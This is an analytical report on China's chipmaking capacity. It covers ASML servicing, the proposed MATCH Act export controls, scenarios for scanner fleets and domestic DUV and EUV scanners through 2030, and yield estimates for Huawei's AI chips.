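According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate tools and replace parts. Fedasiuk and Torres write that DUV machines need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site in China. Both accounts can be true if the six-monthly work is a major service and the resident engineers handle everything else.

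Maintaining a scanner can involve several companies. For example, a DUV scanner gets its light from an excimer laser, which wears out. An ASML engineer replaces the laser, but it usually comes from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. A fab that lost ASML's engineers but could still buy lasers would be much better off than one that lost access to both.

Servicing also includes software. Engineers can diagnose faults remotely, update the scanner's firmware and adjust its corrections as parts age. Without this work, a scanner might keep running but place patterns less accurately. Advanced chips would be affected first, because a scanner too inaccurate for multipatterning may still be accurate enough for 28 nm. The first sign of trouble could therefore be lower yield at 7 nm, well before wafer starts fall.

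The US already bars its toolmakers, including KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials, from servicing equipment in China's advanced fabs. The Dutch and Japanese governments still let their companies do so, even for machines the companies could no longer sell to the same fab. ASML can therefore maintain scanners at plants it knows make 7 nm chips.

### What the MATCH Act would change

The MATCH Act would end this difference between American and allied companies. As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) would cover all immersion scanners "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", as well as some etching and deposition tools, including those that make the vertical connections in stacked memory. US agencies would have to refuse licences to export this equipment to anywhere in China or to service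 it there. The main exception is for existing fabs owned by companies from outside China and the other countries the bill targets.

The bill would apply stricter rules to what it calls covered facilities. These include every advanced-node fab in China except those under the same exception, and any plant that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker has ever owned or controlled. Affiliates and joint ventures count too. Companies could not supply these plants with any item under US jurisdiction, even one whose controlled American content is only slightly above zero. The bill's definition of servicing includes repair, calibration, remote diagnosis, software updates, training and maintenance advice.

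These terms would close most of the loopholes in the present controls. SMIC could no longer get around them by moving a scanner from an old fab to a new one, because ASML could not sell it the scanner at all. A countrywide ban on immersion scanners would also cover front companies that are not on the Entity List. Smugglers could still try to import a machine in pieces, but Fedasiuk and Torres point out that assembling a scanner from components is much harder than buying one.

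The US could not impose all this on Dutch and Japanese companies immediately. Its agencies would first have 150 days, extendable once by up to 90 days, to persuade allied governments to adopt equivalent controls. If an ally still refused, the US would claim jurisdiction over that country's machines under the foreign direct product rule, which applies American controls to foreign goods made with American technology. ASML is exposed to this rule because its scanners contain American parts such as Cymer's light sources. Penalties for violating it could include fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology.

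The notice period also gives Chinese firms up to 240 days to stockpile. If they received immersion scanners at the 2024 rate, they would add about 60 in that time. The bill requires agencies that want the 90-day extension to report what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

The House text of the bill, as introduced, would expire after five years. If it became law in 2027, it would last until 2032, long enough to affect capacity in 2030. ChinaTalk describes the bill as making the controls permanent so that no future president could relax them alone, but the House text would prevent this only until it expired.

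### Where the bill stood in December 2026

Members of both chambers introduced versions of the MATCH Act in April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it. In July Senator Banks's office (2026) circulated a report that many in the tech industry significantly opposed this and two related chip bills. Support grew in November after a scandal over Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and a businesswoman whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limiting chip exports, and that Republicans wanted to add restrictions to the annual defence bill.

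On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three bills to the defence package. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. But negotiators had softened the terms on servicing. According to Faisal, the new terms would let ASML and other toolmakers keep servicing restricted machines in China if the US gave permission, instead of banning the work outright. This is a big change because the US could use that permission in negotiations with Beijing or The Hague.

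Five days later, even the softened version looked less certain. IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought the bill was too broad and might be delayed until 2027 if Congress couldn't amend it in time. He still expected enough support in Congress to continue restricting China's access to chip technology. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, was on his way to Washington to argue against the bill, and the EU's trade commissioner had said that allies should agree on such controls together.

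The Dutch government accepts controls in principle but objects to American ones that apply to Dutch companies. A similar objection succeeded in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told companies to carry on, and Washington withdrew the order within months. ChinaTalk thinks the MATCH Act would cause less conflict, partly because negotiations have gone on for years and partly because the Netherlands and Japan already accept the American rule in some smuggling cases. It also expects the administration to enforce the law no more than it has to.

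### How quickly output would fall without ASML

Nobody has published measurements of how long a modern scanner fleet lasts without its maker's support. The most pessimistic view comes from unnamed experts cited by ChinaTalk, who suggest that all the affected tools would be inoperable within a year. If a scanner needs a major service every six months, it would miss two in that time, which makes serious trouble plausible but doesn't establish that every machine would stop.

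The closest precedent is the loss of support for American equipment. SMIC's advanced fabs rely on American tools for etching, deposition and inspection, and SMIC has expanded its 7 nm capacity even though the makers can no longer service them. Losing the maker's support therefore does not necessarily shut down a fab within a year, and the American case is good evidence against a sudden collapse of the whole line. It is weaker evidence about lithography, because Chinese toolmakers are strongest in etching and deposition, where a fab can replace a failing machine with a local one. A fab can't yet do that with an advanced scanner.

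Chinese fabs would also keep many of the engineers who service their tools. ASML and Tokyo Electron recruit their field engineers for China locally, and toolmakers often use subcontractors. If ASML had to leave, SMIC could hire the same engineers, probably at higher pay. But some specialised jobs need staff from the Netherlands, and former ASML engineers would lose access to the company's software updates and experts. The fabs' upgrade projects presumably help, because engineers who can improve a scanner's overlay have learned a lot about maintaining it.

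ChinaTalk considers parts a bigger problem than people. The Chinese company RSLaser might supply replacement light sources, and unauthorised vendors already sell parts based on leaked designs. It is unclear how good these replacements are or how many a large fleet would need. ChinaTalk thinks the bill is vague about whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could keep supplying lasers after ASML withdrew. The House text seems stricter, because it covers components as well as whole machines, so Cymer at least could not legally supply SMIC. Gigaphoton's position would depend more on how Japan and the US enforced the rules.

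The notice period would give fabs time to stockpile parts. Stockpiling works well for parts that wear out at a predictable rate and can be stored without degrading. It is less useful for expensive parts that seldom fail, because a fab can't easily predict which ones it will need.

A fab can get those parts by stripping one scanner to keep others running. China has several hundred DUV machines, many of them from a few similar models, so it has plenty that it could strip. Each stripped machine supplies one of every part, which works well if the other machines break down for different reasons. It helps much less if they all wear out the same component, since that component is likely to be worn in the stripped machine too. A fab would lose roughly 10% of its capacity a year if it had to strip one machine in ten each year to keep the other nine at full output.

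Stanciuc reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. ASML has a commercial interest in this argument, and Chinese firms already have a strong incentive to replace its machines. Still, a ban would give Chinese fabs more reason to accept a poor local scanner if the alternative was no scanner.

### Three paths to 2030

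The following paths all start from SemiAnalysis's estimate of 60,000 wspm for SMIC at the end of 2026 and use the ratio of 1,000 wspm per scanner. They assume that only the number of working scanners limits capacity.

With continued purchases, China is assumed to import 60 immersion scanners a year, two-thirds of the 2024 figure, and to use a third of them for advanced logic. The import figure allows for lower sales since the stockpiling of 2024, and the one-third share allows for demand from memory and mature fabs.

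Under the frozen-fleet path, Chinese fabs get no new scanners after 2026, but ASML continues to maintain the old ones. The softened MATCH Act would have roughly this effect if the US usually granted permission for servicing. Under the third path, servicing also stops at the end of 2027, and the fleet then loses a fixed share of its output each year. Servicing would stop around then if Congress passed the bill in spring 2027 and the agencies used all 240 days. The yearly loss rates are assumptions chosen to cover a wide range.

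| Path | Scanners for advanced logic, or the equivalent, at end of 2030 | Wafer starts per month |
|---|---|---|
| Continued purchases, a third to advanced logic | 140 | 140,000 |
| Continued purchases, half to advanced logic | 180 | 180,000 |
| Frozen fleet | 60 | 60,000 |
| Frozen fleet, plus 30 scanners from other Chinese fabs | 90 | 90,000 |
| 10% loss a year from end of 2027 | 44 | 44,000 |
| 20% loss a year | 31 | 31,000 |
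| 40% loss a year | 13 | 13,000 |

The 140,000 wspm in the first row equals what SMIC would reach if it kept adding 20,000 wspm a year, the increase SemiAnalysis expects for 2027. So SemiAnalysis's forecast doesn't require an unusual number of scanners. The first-row path is the most sensitive to the assumed capacity per scanner. The same purchases would bring total capacity to 100,000 wspm if each scanner supported only 500 wspm, and to about 212,000 if each supported 1,900. This assumption doesn't affect the simple freeze or the paths with yearly losses, because those only scale the starting capacity.

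The government's reported 2030 target of 520,000 wspm looks difficult to reach even with open trade. At the cautious ratio, it would take about 460 more scanners for advanced logic alone, or 115 a year, which is more than the roughly 90 that China bought for all purposes in 2024. At 1,900 wspm per scanner, it would take about 60 a year, which is feasible only if memory and mature fabs get almost none.

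A fleet with no new scanners might not keep its capacity at 60,000 wafers either. If SMIC moves to denser processes without EUV, it will have to print more of the layers in several passes. Going from two passes to four on a dozen layers would raise the total per wafer from 92 passes to 116 and cut wafer output by about a fifth. If immersion scanners print only those dozen layers, output would fall by half. The denser process would make up for some of the loss by putting more transistors on each wafer.

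The paths with yearly losses are probably too pessimistic about advanced chips, because China could move scanners from other fabs. Suppose it has 300 immersion scanners, a round number in line with AEI's "several hundred", and loses 20% of them a year for three years. About 154 would still work at the end of 2030. Advanced fabs could use 60 of those to stay at 60,000 wspm, provided the machines were accurate enough for multipatterning. Even a loss of 40% a year would leave about 65.

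This would cut the other fabs from 240 scanners to 94 in the 20% case and to about five in the 40% case. Officials already help decide which chip designers get advanced wafers, so they might well be willing to give up some production of older logic chips. Taking scanners from CXMT would make much less sense while memory limits accelerator output.

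## When Chinese-made scanners could add capacity

If the US and its allies stopped ASML from selling scanners to China, Chinese fabs could add advanced capacity only by moving existing machines from other work or using Chinese ones. A state-owned group in Shanghai began making immersion scanners in 2026 and reportedly plans to build about 25 by the end of 2027. If these were as fast as ASML's and were used only for advanced logic, they would support about 25,000 wafers a month. In 2030 they will probably support closer to 4,000 to 12,000, because they are likely to be slower and memory makers will get some of them. In the most detailed public forecast, large-scale 7 nm production on Chinese scanners doesn't begin until the mid-2030s, but the scanners could help sooner by taking over easier work and freeing ASML's machines for advanced chips.

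### Who makes the machines

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been trying to build DUV scanners since 2002, with little commercial success. The best scanner it regularly produces is a dry model for 90 nm chips. In Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*, an executive at another toolmaker recalls seeing an SMEE machine that had been in a customer's fab for a year and still didn't work properly. In December 2025 SMEE won a government contract for a scanner with a resolution of only 110 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* treats the contract as a useful guide to what the company can reliably make.

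Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2022, has moved faster. Its parent, SiCarrier, is a toolmaker widely linked to Huawei, although Huawei denies any affiliation. By September 2025 SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner, according to TrendForce's *SMIC Said to Test Chinese-Made DUV Lithography Tool from SiCarrier Affiliate* (2025). The machine can print 28 nm-class features in one exposure. The Financial Times compared it with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from 2008 or 2009.

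In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company had started making immersion scanners and planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Reuters identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, in a story that The Straits Times ran as *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* (2026). Aishengna has absorbed teams from Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and its first customers are SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT. DIGITIMES reported that Aishengna had already delivered five machines by the end of July (*China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*, 2026).

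Later reports are more optimistic but hard to reconcile with earlier ones. In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng would produce 12 DUV machines by the end of 2026, as summarized in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026). TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* notes that Yuliangsheng is building its own machine in this account, while the July reports described Aishengna as absorbing Yuliangsheng's staff. The 12 may include Aishengna's five, or prototypes that will never print a commercial wafer, so adding the two figures could overstate capacity.

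In November SMEE said that more than 90% of the key components in its front-end systems (those that print circuits on wafers, as opposed to packaging tools) were Chinese, and that the equipment was moving into volume production (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). The claim may refer largely to dry scanners. The percentage is also a poor measure of independence, since the remaining foreign components could include the lens and the laser.

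Those are the parts that Chinese suppliers find hardest to make. Yuliangsheng's machine uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which told the Financial Times that it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders said the lenses could have come from China's secondary market. If they were taken from old ASML scanners, each new Chinese machine would use up part of an existing one, and the number of working scanners would grow by less than the number produced. It would also be hard to find 20 lenses a year this way.

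Huawei is investing in replacements. Its venture arm and a fund it backs have both put money into Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics. The fund paid about $15 million for a 37% stake in 2023, a small sum for developing a replacement for Zeiss's optics. For light sources, the main Chinese candidate is RSLaser, which has supplied SMEE's older machines. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that building a light source is easy but keeping one stable at such high power is difficult.

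TrendForce's *China Reportedly Mass-Produces Immersion DUV Tools* (2026) also reports that some critical parts still come from Japan, and that delays at local suppliers slowed production in 2026. The plan for 20 machines in 2027 therefore depends on suppliers that struggled to support five, and on imports that Japan could stop.

### From a working scanner to 7 nm chips

Making scanners in volume is much harder than making one that works, and a fab may then need years to produce 7 nm chips on them in volume. ASML's history shows how long this can take. ASML (2004) described its first immersion scanner, the XT:1250i, as a pre-production machine for the 65 nm node. According to Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets*, the company then spent years removing defects that kept immersion out of high-volume manufacturing, including those caused by air bubbles in the water.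 It shipped the NXT:1950i in 2009 and the NXT:1980Di, which can make 7 nm chips with multipatterning, in 2015. TSMC began commercial 7 nm production in 2018, 14 years after the first immersion scanner.

China's machines are still near the start of this process. SMIC and Huawei are testing Yuliangsheng's scanner on simpler chips while engineers refine it, though it is eventually meant to make AI chips. Fabs that have bought the domestic machines still use ASML's for production. By August 2026, nobody had published the speed or overlay of a Chinese immersion scanner, the two figures most needed to judge its usefulness.

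There is some evidence that the Chinese machine is much slower than ASML's. In ANI's *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026), Kim Hyung-jun, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, describes it as a single-stage tool. A scanner has to measure each wafer's surface and position before exposing it. ASML's machines have two stages, so they can measure one wafer while exposing another. A single-stage machine has to do these steps in turn, which alone would halve its output if both took equally long.

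Shim Dae-yong, a former SK Hynix vice president quoted in the same article, thinks it will take at least two to three years to find out whether the machine is suitable for stable mass production. SK Hynix needed that long to get good yields after it adopted ASML's immersion scanners, even though ASML was an experienced supplier. On this schedule, SMIC could finish proving the first five machines between mid-2028 and mid-2029. The 20 planned for 2027 would follow in 2029 or 2030, or somewhat earlier if the fabs can apply what they learned from the first batch.

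### The base-rate forecast

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a 2026 collaboration between the AI Futures Project and The Substrate, uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese immersion scanners that can make 7 nm chips will be in large-scale commercial use. It does the same for Chinese EUV scanners for 5 nm chips and better.

The forecast uses two methods, each of which produces an early and a late date. The industry method measures how long the global industry took to go from first development to commercial maturity, then adds that time to the date when China started. The product method identifies the ASML machines most similar to China's best current one, then adds the time ASML and its customers needed from that point.

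| Milestone and method | Time taken outside China | Chinese starting point | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, industry (early) | 30 years, from the first DUV research tool (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | SMEE's founding, 2002 | 2032 |
| Immersion, industry (late) | 27 years, from ASML's first krypton fluoride scanner (1991) to 2018 | SMEE's first krypton fluoride scanner, 2011 | 2038 |
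| Immersion, product (early) | 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to the NXT:1980Di (2015) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2033 |
| Immersion, product (late) | 11 years, from 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm production (2018) | Yuliangsheng's prototype, 2025 | 2036 |
| EUV, industry (early) | 23 years, from a research consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm production (2020) | The "Made in China 2025" plan, 2015 | 2038 |
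| EUV, industry (late) | 23 years, as above | Start of serious development, 2021 | 2044 |
| EUV, product (early) | 12 years, from ASML's demonstration tools of 2008 to 2020 | Chinese prototype, 2025 | 2037 |
| EUV, product (late) | 14 years, from the demonstration tools of 2006 to 2020 | Chinese prototype, 2025 | 2039 |

(Krypton fluoride lasers are an older DUV light source with a longer wavelength than the one in immersion scanners.)

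The midpoints for immersion are 2035 by the industry method and about 2034 or 2035 by the product method. For EUV, they are 2041 by the industry method and 2038 by the product method. The AI Futures Project treats these dates as a starting point that should be adjusted for other evidence, and argues that forecasting either milestone for the 2020s requires a strong justification.

### How far to trust the base rates

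Both methods use ASML's history and TSMC's 2018 date, so their agreement is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent. The forecast leaves out Nikon because ASML has 98.7% of the immersion market, and only ASML has commercialized EUV. Relying on ASML probably makes the dates too early, if it biases them at all, because it excludes companies that failed. Canon and Nikon both tried to develop EUV but never commercialized it.

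The industry method also depends on uncertain starting dates. Adding the 27-year gap to 2002 and the 30-year gap to 2011 widens the range from 2032–2038 to 2029–2041, though these pairings are less logical because they match the start of one effort with the first product of another.

A bigger problem is that latecomers don't repeat each stage at the original speed. The global industry took 16 years to get from its first DUV research tool to its first immersion scanner. Yuliangsheng had an immersion prototype about three years after it was founded. It had help from SMEE's staff and used foreign lenses. Counting from a starting date is therefore a poor way to predict how quickly a company like this will progress.

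The product method is better because it starts from what China can already do, but its result depends on which ASML machine is the right match for Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype. If the prototype was as good as the NXT:1950i of 2009, the range moves two years earlier, to 2031–2034. If it was closer to ASML's first immersion scanner, from 2004, the range becomes 2036–2039. Determining the right match requires knowing the prototype's overlay and speed.

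Chinese firms also have several advantages that ASML did not. They know which approaches worked, can read ASML's patents and can take apart its machines. They have hired former ASML employees, and people in the Chinese EUV project said the prototype would have been nearly impossible without those hires. The third phase of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its targets. The AI Futures Project says AI could also speed up software development and simulation, though much of the work will still depend on physical experiments.

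SMIC's experience is probably the most important advantage for 7 nm. ASML had scanners capable of 7 nm in 2015, but TSMC did not start commercial production until 2018. SMIC has made 7 nm-class chips since 2021, so a Chinese toolmaker has a customer that already knows how to use such a machine. That could remove most of the final three years from the late product estimate.

Other differences could slow China down. Zeiss and the laser maker Trumpf were already world leaders when they began working on EUV with ASML, while many of China's suppliers grew out of university research. Chinese fabs have been reluctant to risk production on domestic scanners, and their engineers may find it harder to tell whether a fault comes from the scanner or from another part of the process. Chinese producers have less than 1% of the market even for DUV photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that a scanner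 exposes.

To reach large-scale 7 nm production by the end of 2029, Chinese firms would have to do in about four and a half years what took ASML and TSMC eight to eleven, which seems possible but unlikely. In an ambitious Chinese proposal, prominent academics and executives from companies including Naura and YMTC suggested that by 2030 China should have stable 14 nm production but only a trial 7 nm line, both using domestic equipment. However, a line using only Chinese tools is a stricter goal than a line with a few Chinese scanners, so the proposal doesn't rule out a small contribution from Chinese scanners before then.

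### Why UBS and Dylan Patel give earlier dates

UBS expects China to reach high-volume manufacturing of immersion machines within two to five years, according to TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. Counting from 2026, that means 2028 to 2031. This range appears to cover only production of the machines, and fabs would then need time to make 7 nm chips on them. Adding the two to three years that Shim suggests gives 2030 to 2034, which overlaps with the AI Futures Project's range.

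SemiAnalysis's Dylan Patel predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully domestic DUV tools, along with EUV tools that were not yet commercial. Because "fully domestic" describes where the parts come from, China could meet the DUV prediction with a few slow scanners that print 28 nm chips, or miss it while running hundreds of scanners with Japanese lasers. Capacity in 2030 depends more on the number and accuracy of the machines than on the origin of every part, unless Japan or Europe cuts off supplies.

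The three forecasts disagree less than their dates suggest. All are compatible with Chinese scanners doing some commercial work by 2029 or 2030, and with JP Morgan's warning in July that making a handful of tools is different from making tools fit for high-volume manufacturing. Only the AI Futures Project's forecast directly addresses large-scale 7 nm production, and Lin Qingyuan's view that the machines will take several years to approach ASML's productivity gives no reason to move that forecast's date into the 2020s.

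### What 25 machines could add

At the earlier ratio of about 1,000 wafer starts per month (wspm) for each ASML scanner, the 25 machines planned for 2026 and 2027 would support 25,000 wspm if they were as productive as ASML's, or 12,500 if they were half as productive. These figures assume that all the machines go to advanced logic and that the fabs have finished testing them. But SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT will share the machines, and some will go to older nodes. If a third go to advanced logic, the same share assumed for imports, they would support about 8,000 wspm at full productivity or 4,000 at half.

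| Machines working by the end of 2030 | Share for advanced logic | At full ASML productivity | At half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | All | 25,000 wspm | 12,500 wspm |
| 25 | A third | 8,300 wspm | 4,200 wspm |
| 65 (40 more in 2028) | All | 65,000 wspm | 32,500 wspm |
| 65 (40 more in 2028) | A third | 21,700 wspm | 10,800 wspm |

The larger fleet requires production to double from 20 scanners in 2027 to 40 in 2028. Scanners that China makes in 2029 or later would probably still be in testing for most of 2030. SMIC and its packagers then need eight months to finish an accelerator, so the first AI chips made with those scanners would not be ready until 2031. Scanners beyond those in the table would therefore have little effect on how many AI chips China can make by the end of the decade.

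Even 25,000 wspm would more than double the national output that Nikkei's sources described in early 2026, but it would add only about 40% to SemiAnalysis's figure of 60,000 for SMIC at the end of that year. Domestic scanner production also falls well short of replacing ASML's machines. Twenty domestic scanners a year running at half speed would equal ten imported ones, while the continued-purchases path assumed 60 imports a year. ASML shipped 131 immersion scanners in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*.

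A Chinese scanner can add advanced capacity without printing the finest layers of a 7 nm chip. On the earlier assumptions, a wafer goes through about 104 passes, of which about 36 are for the dozen critical layers. If Chinese machines handled some of the other 68 and SMIC kept its ASML scanners for the critical ones, the 25 machines would still add as much as 25,000 wspm at full productivity, because every pass they took over would free an ASML scanner for another pass. SMIC could do this before the Chinese machines reach the overlay that multipatterning needs, and so before China meets the AI Futures Project's milestone.

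The gain would be smaller if dry scanners already print most of the coarser layers, as they usually do. Mixing makes of scanner also makes the layers harder to align, because each lens distorts the image slightly differently. It would be simpler to put Chinese scanners in fabs that make 28 nm chips and move those fabs' ASML machines to 7 nm lines. If Chinese scanners were half as productive as ASML's, two of them would free one ASML machine. HotHardware expects a similar split, with Chinese machines making memory and supporting chips while ASML's continue to make AI chips.

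Memory makers may need the new machines less for now, because CXMT and YMTC have reportedly stockpiled enough ASML scanners for three years of expansion, according to TNW. That would leave more of the Chinese machines for logic fabs, though CXMT is also among their first customers. Lin Qingyuan and ASML's finance chief both think export restrictions could speed up the domestic effort. Lin's reason is that the restrictions could push fabs to work with local suppliers.

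### EUV before 2030

Chinese EUV machines are very unlikely to add any capacity by 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a government project in Shenzhen had built a prototype, partly from components of older ASML machines. It generates EUV light but had not exposed a wafer when Tom's Hardware reviewed the project in August 2026. The government wants it to make working chips by 2028, but Reuters' sources thought 2030 was more realistic. Commercial production would still be far off at that point. ASML shipped its first EUV demonstration tools in 2006, and chipmakers did not use its machines in commercial production until 2019.

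Weak EUV light sources are one reason for the long wait. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex demonstrated a source of just over 15 watts, as Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reported. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts with a different design, but ASML's production sources deliver about 600. A scanner with a 15-watt source would take about 40 times as long to expose each wafer as one with ASML's. Langdao Silex expects to commercialise its source in three to five years, and a complete scanner also needs mirrors, stages and a vacuum system.

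Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, reports that experts doubt China can develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. UBS analysts agree. They compared patents for light sources and lasers and placed China about where ASML was in 2004, some 15 years before ASML mass-produced EUV tools. If China took as long from 2026, it would reach mass production in 2041, in the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. Richard Yu of Huawei confirmed in October that China was developing its own EUV machines, but WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reports no timetable.

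### Other tools that could hold back a new line

More scanners add capacity only if fabs can also get the tools for the other chipmaking steps. China's semiconductor industry association says domestic equipment made up 35% of Chinese fabs' equipment purchases in 2025. Goldman estimated 26% for the same year, so the two probably count different things. Chinese suppliers' share was more than 40% in etching and deposition, 25% in measurement and inspection, and 18% in lithography. Most of their lithography sales were packaging tools and machines for older chips.

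China's strength in etching and deposition helps with multipatterning, so inspection seems more likely to be the next bottleneck after lithography. A fab that uses unfamiliar scanners needs more measurements to find out why its wafers fail, and American firms can no longer service their equipment in China's advanced fabs. SiCarrier showed about 30 products, including measurement tools, at a trade fair in March 2025, but this is weak evidence that the tools work on a 7 nm line.

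Fabs now have to take more risks with domestic tools because, since the end of 2025, at least half of the equipment for new capacity has had to be Chinese. A fab could meet that quota with etching and deposition tools and still buy ASML's scanners, so the rule doesn't guarantee sales for domestic scanner makers. Nikkei Asia reported that SMIC and CXMT had lost significant yield because of domestic equipment but kept testing it. If these losses continue, some of the wafers added by new Chinese tools will have fewer good dies than SMIC's wafers do today.

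## How far yields could rise

Higher yields would give China more AI chips from the same scanners and wafers. If SMIC halves the defect density on its wafers by 2030, each wafer will provide about 1.7 times as many working dies for a chip like the Ascend 950. Matching what TSMC achieved at 7 nm in 2020 would raise that only to about 1.8 times. These gains are smaller than the differences between forecasts of wafer capacity. But nobody outside SMIC and Huawei knows current yields. Published figures for the same Ascend die range from about 20% to 50%, and most come from anonymous sources.

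### From defects to working dies

The worked example used the standard formula for defects that fall at random:

> yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin 9020 phone processor. It assumes that 70% of these dies work, which implies a defect density of −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37, or about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At that density, 35% of 400 mm² dies would work, but only 18% of 665 mm² dies and 12% of 800 mm² dies. Halving the density to 0.13 would raise the yield to 59% at 400 mm² and 42% at 665 mm².

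The formula does reasonably well on TSMC's record. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when the company moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. Nvidia's main AI chip that year had an 826 mm² die, which implies a density of 0.11. The formula then predicts a 92% yield for Apple's 83 mm² A12 phone processor, and CSIS reports more than 90%. (The match would mean little if someone had calculated the 41.5% from a defect density in the first place.)

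It is still a rough model. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched for the same average number of defects. A common yield formula that allows for clustering is (1 + *DA*/α)^(−α), where *D* is defect density, *A* is die area and a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2 and the same 70% yield for the phone chip, yields would be 41% at 400 mm² and 26% at 665 mm². Other failures aren't random. A badly aligned layer can ruin every die in one part of a wafer, and a die without defects can still be too slow or use too much power.

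### Why Huawei made its dies smaller

Huawei's move from 665 mm² dies in the 910C to 400 mm² dies in the 950 roughly doubles the area of working silicon on each wafer. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, a wafer provides 14 working dies of the larger size or 50 of the smaller, enough for seven 910Cs or twenty-five 950s before packaging losses.

Huawei could have put the same 800 mm² of logic in one die. About 65 dies of that size fit on a wafer and only eight would work, so splitting the logic across two dies triples the number of working chips. However, connecting the two halves takes up some die area, and the split makes packaging harder.

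Reducing defects raises yields less for chips with smaller dies. If SMIC halves its defect density, the number of working dies per wafer will rise 2.4-fold for the 910C but only 1.7-fold for the 950, because Huawei has already gained part of the benefit by making the 950's dies smaller. A forecast that applies the 910C's expected yield improvement to the 950 will therefore be too high.

### What sources have reported

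CSIS gives the most detailed account of SMIC's yields. In early 2025, a source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 Ascend 910B dies on a wafer, or 20%, were fully functional. An unknown share of the others worked with reduced performance, and the rest didn't work at all. SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone processors was 50% to 70%.

At about the same time, the Financial Times reported a much higher yield for Huawei's latest AI chips. It said the yield had risen to nearly 40%, from 20% a year earlier, and that Huawei was aiming for 60%, according to the summary in TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025). Industry sources told CSIS that the 40% figure was wrong and the yield was still 20%. CSIS suggests that the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that worked with reduced performance.

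The arithmetic supports that explanation. The 910B die has 25 AI cores, according to an analysis reported by Tom's Hardware. Suppose the cores fill half the die and Huawei can switch off any defective core. If 20% of dies have no defects, another 16% have defects in just one core and 6% in exactly two. Accepting up to two defective cores would raise the yield from 20% to about 43%, so the two reports could be describing the same wafers. CSIS says Huawei's customers want few degraded chips, but most 910Bs and 910Cs ship with some compute elements disabled, so Huawei evidently does salvage dies.

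Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) cites a Reuters report that put the 910C's yield at 20%, and says that the 910B's was reportedly 50%. These earlier figures are harder to interpret because the 910C contains two of the 910B's logic dies. The yields may differ because the 50% refers to dies that TSMC made for Huawei. At the defect density implied by Nvidia's 2020 yield, 49% of dies this size would work.

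Other yield figures for AI chips are closer to CSIS's. Morgan Stanley used about 30% for the 910B when it cut its forecast, as Zafar reported. Tom's Hardware says Bloomberg put the yield for Cambricon's largest dies at roughly 20%, and adds that Cambricon could sell some of the failed dies as lower-end products.

The claims about a 5 nm-class process are little better than rumours. PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* repeats one analyst's claim of a 20% yield on 3,000 wafers a month. It treats Huawei's Kirin X90 as a 5 nm chip, but Wccftech says the X90 uses a 7 nm process. Wccftech also reports a tipster's claim that SMIC's 5 nm yield was 60% to 70%, which another leaker's source said was made up. Before full-scale production had begun, a press report reposted on the forum SemiWiki put the expected yield at about 30%.

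| Date | Chip or process | Yield | Implied defects per cm² | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Ascend 910C | 20% | 0.24 | Reuters, in Trivium China |
| November 2024 | Ascend 910B | 50% | 0.10 | Trivium China |
| February 2025 | "Latest AI chips" | Nearly 40% | 0.14 | Financial Times, in TrendForce |
| Early 2025 | Ascend 910B | 20% | 0.24 | CSIS |
| Early 2025 | Huawei phone processors | 50% to 70% | 0.51 to 0.26 | CSIS |
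| 2025 | Ascend 910B | About 30% | 0.18 | Morgan Stanley, in Zafar |
| Late 2025 | Cambricon's largest dies | About 20% | Die size unknown | Bloomberg, in Tom's Hardware |
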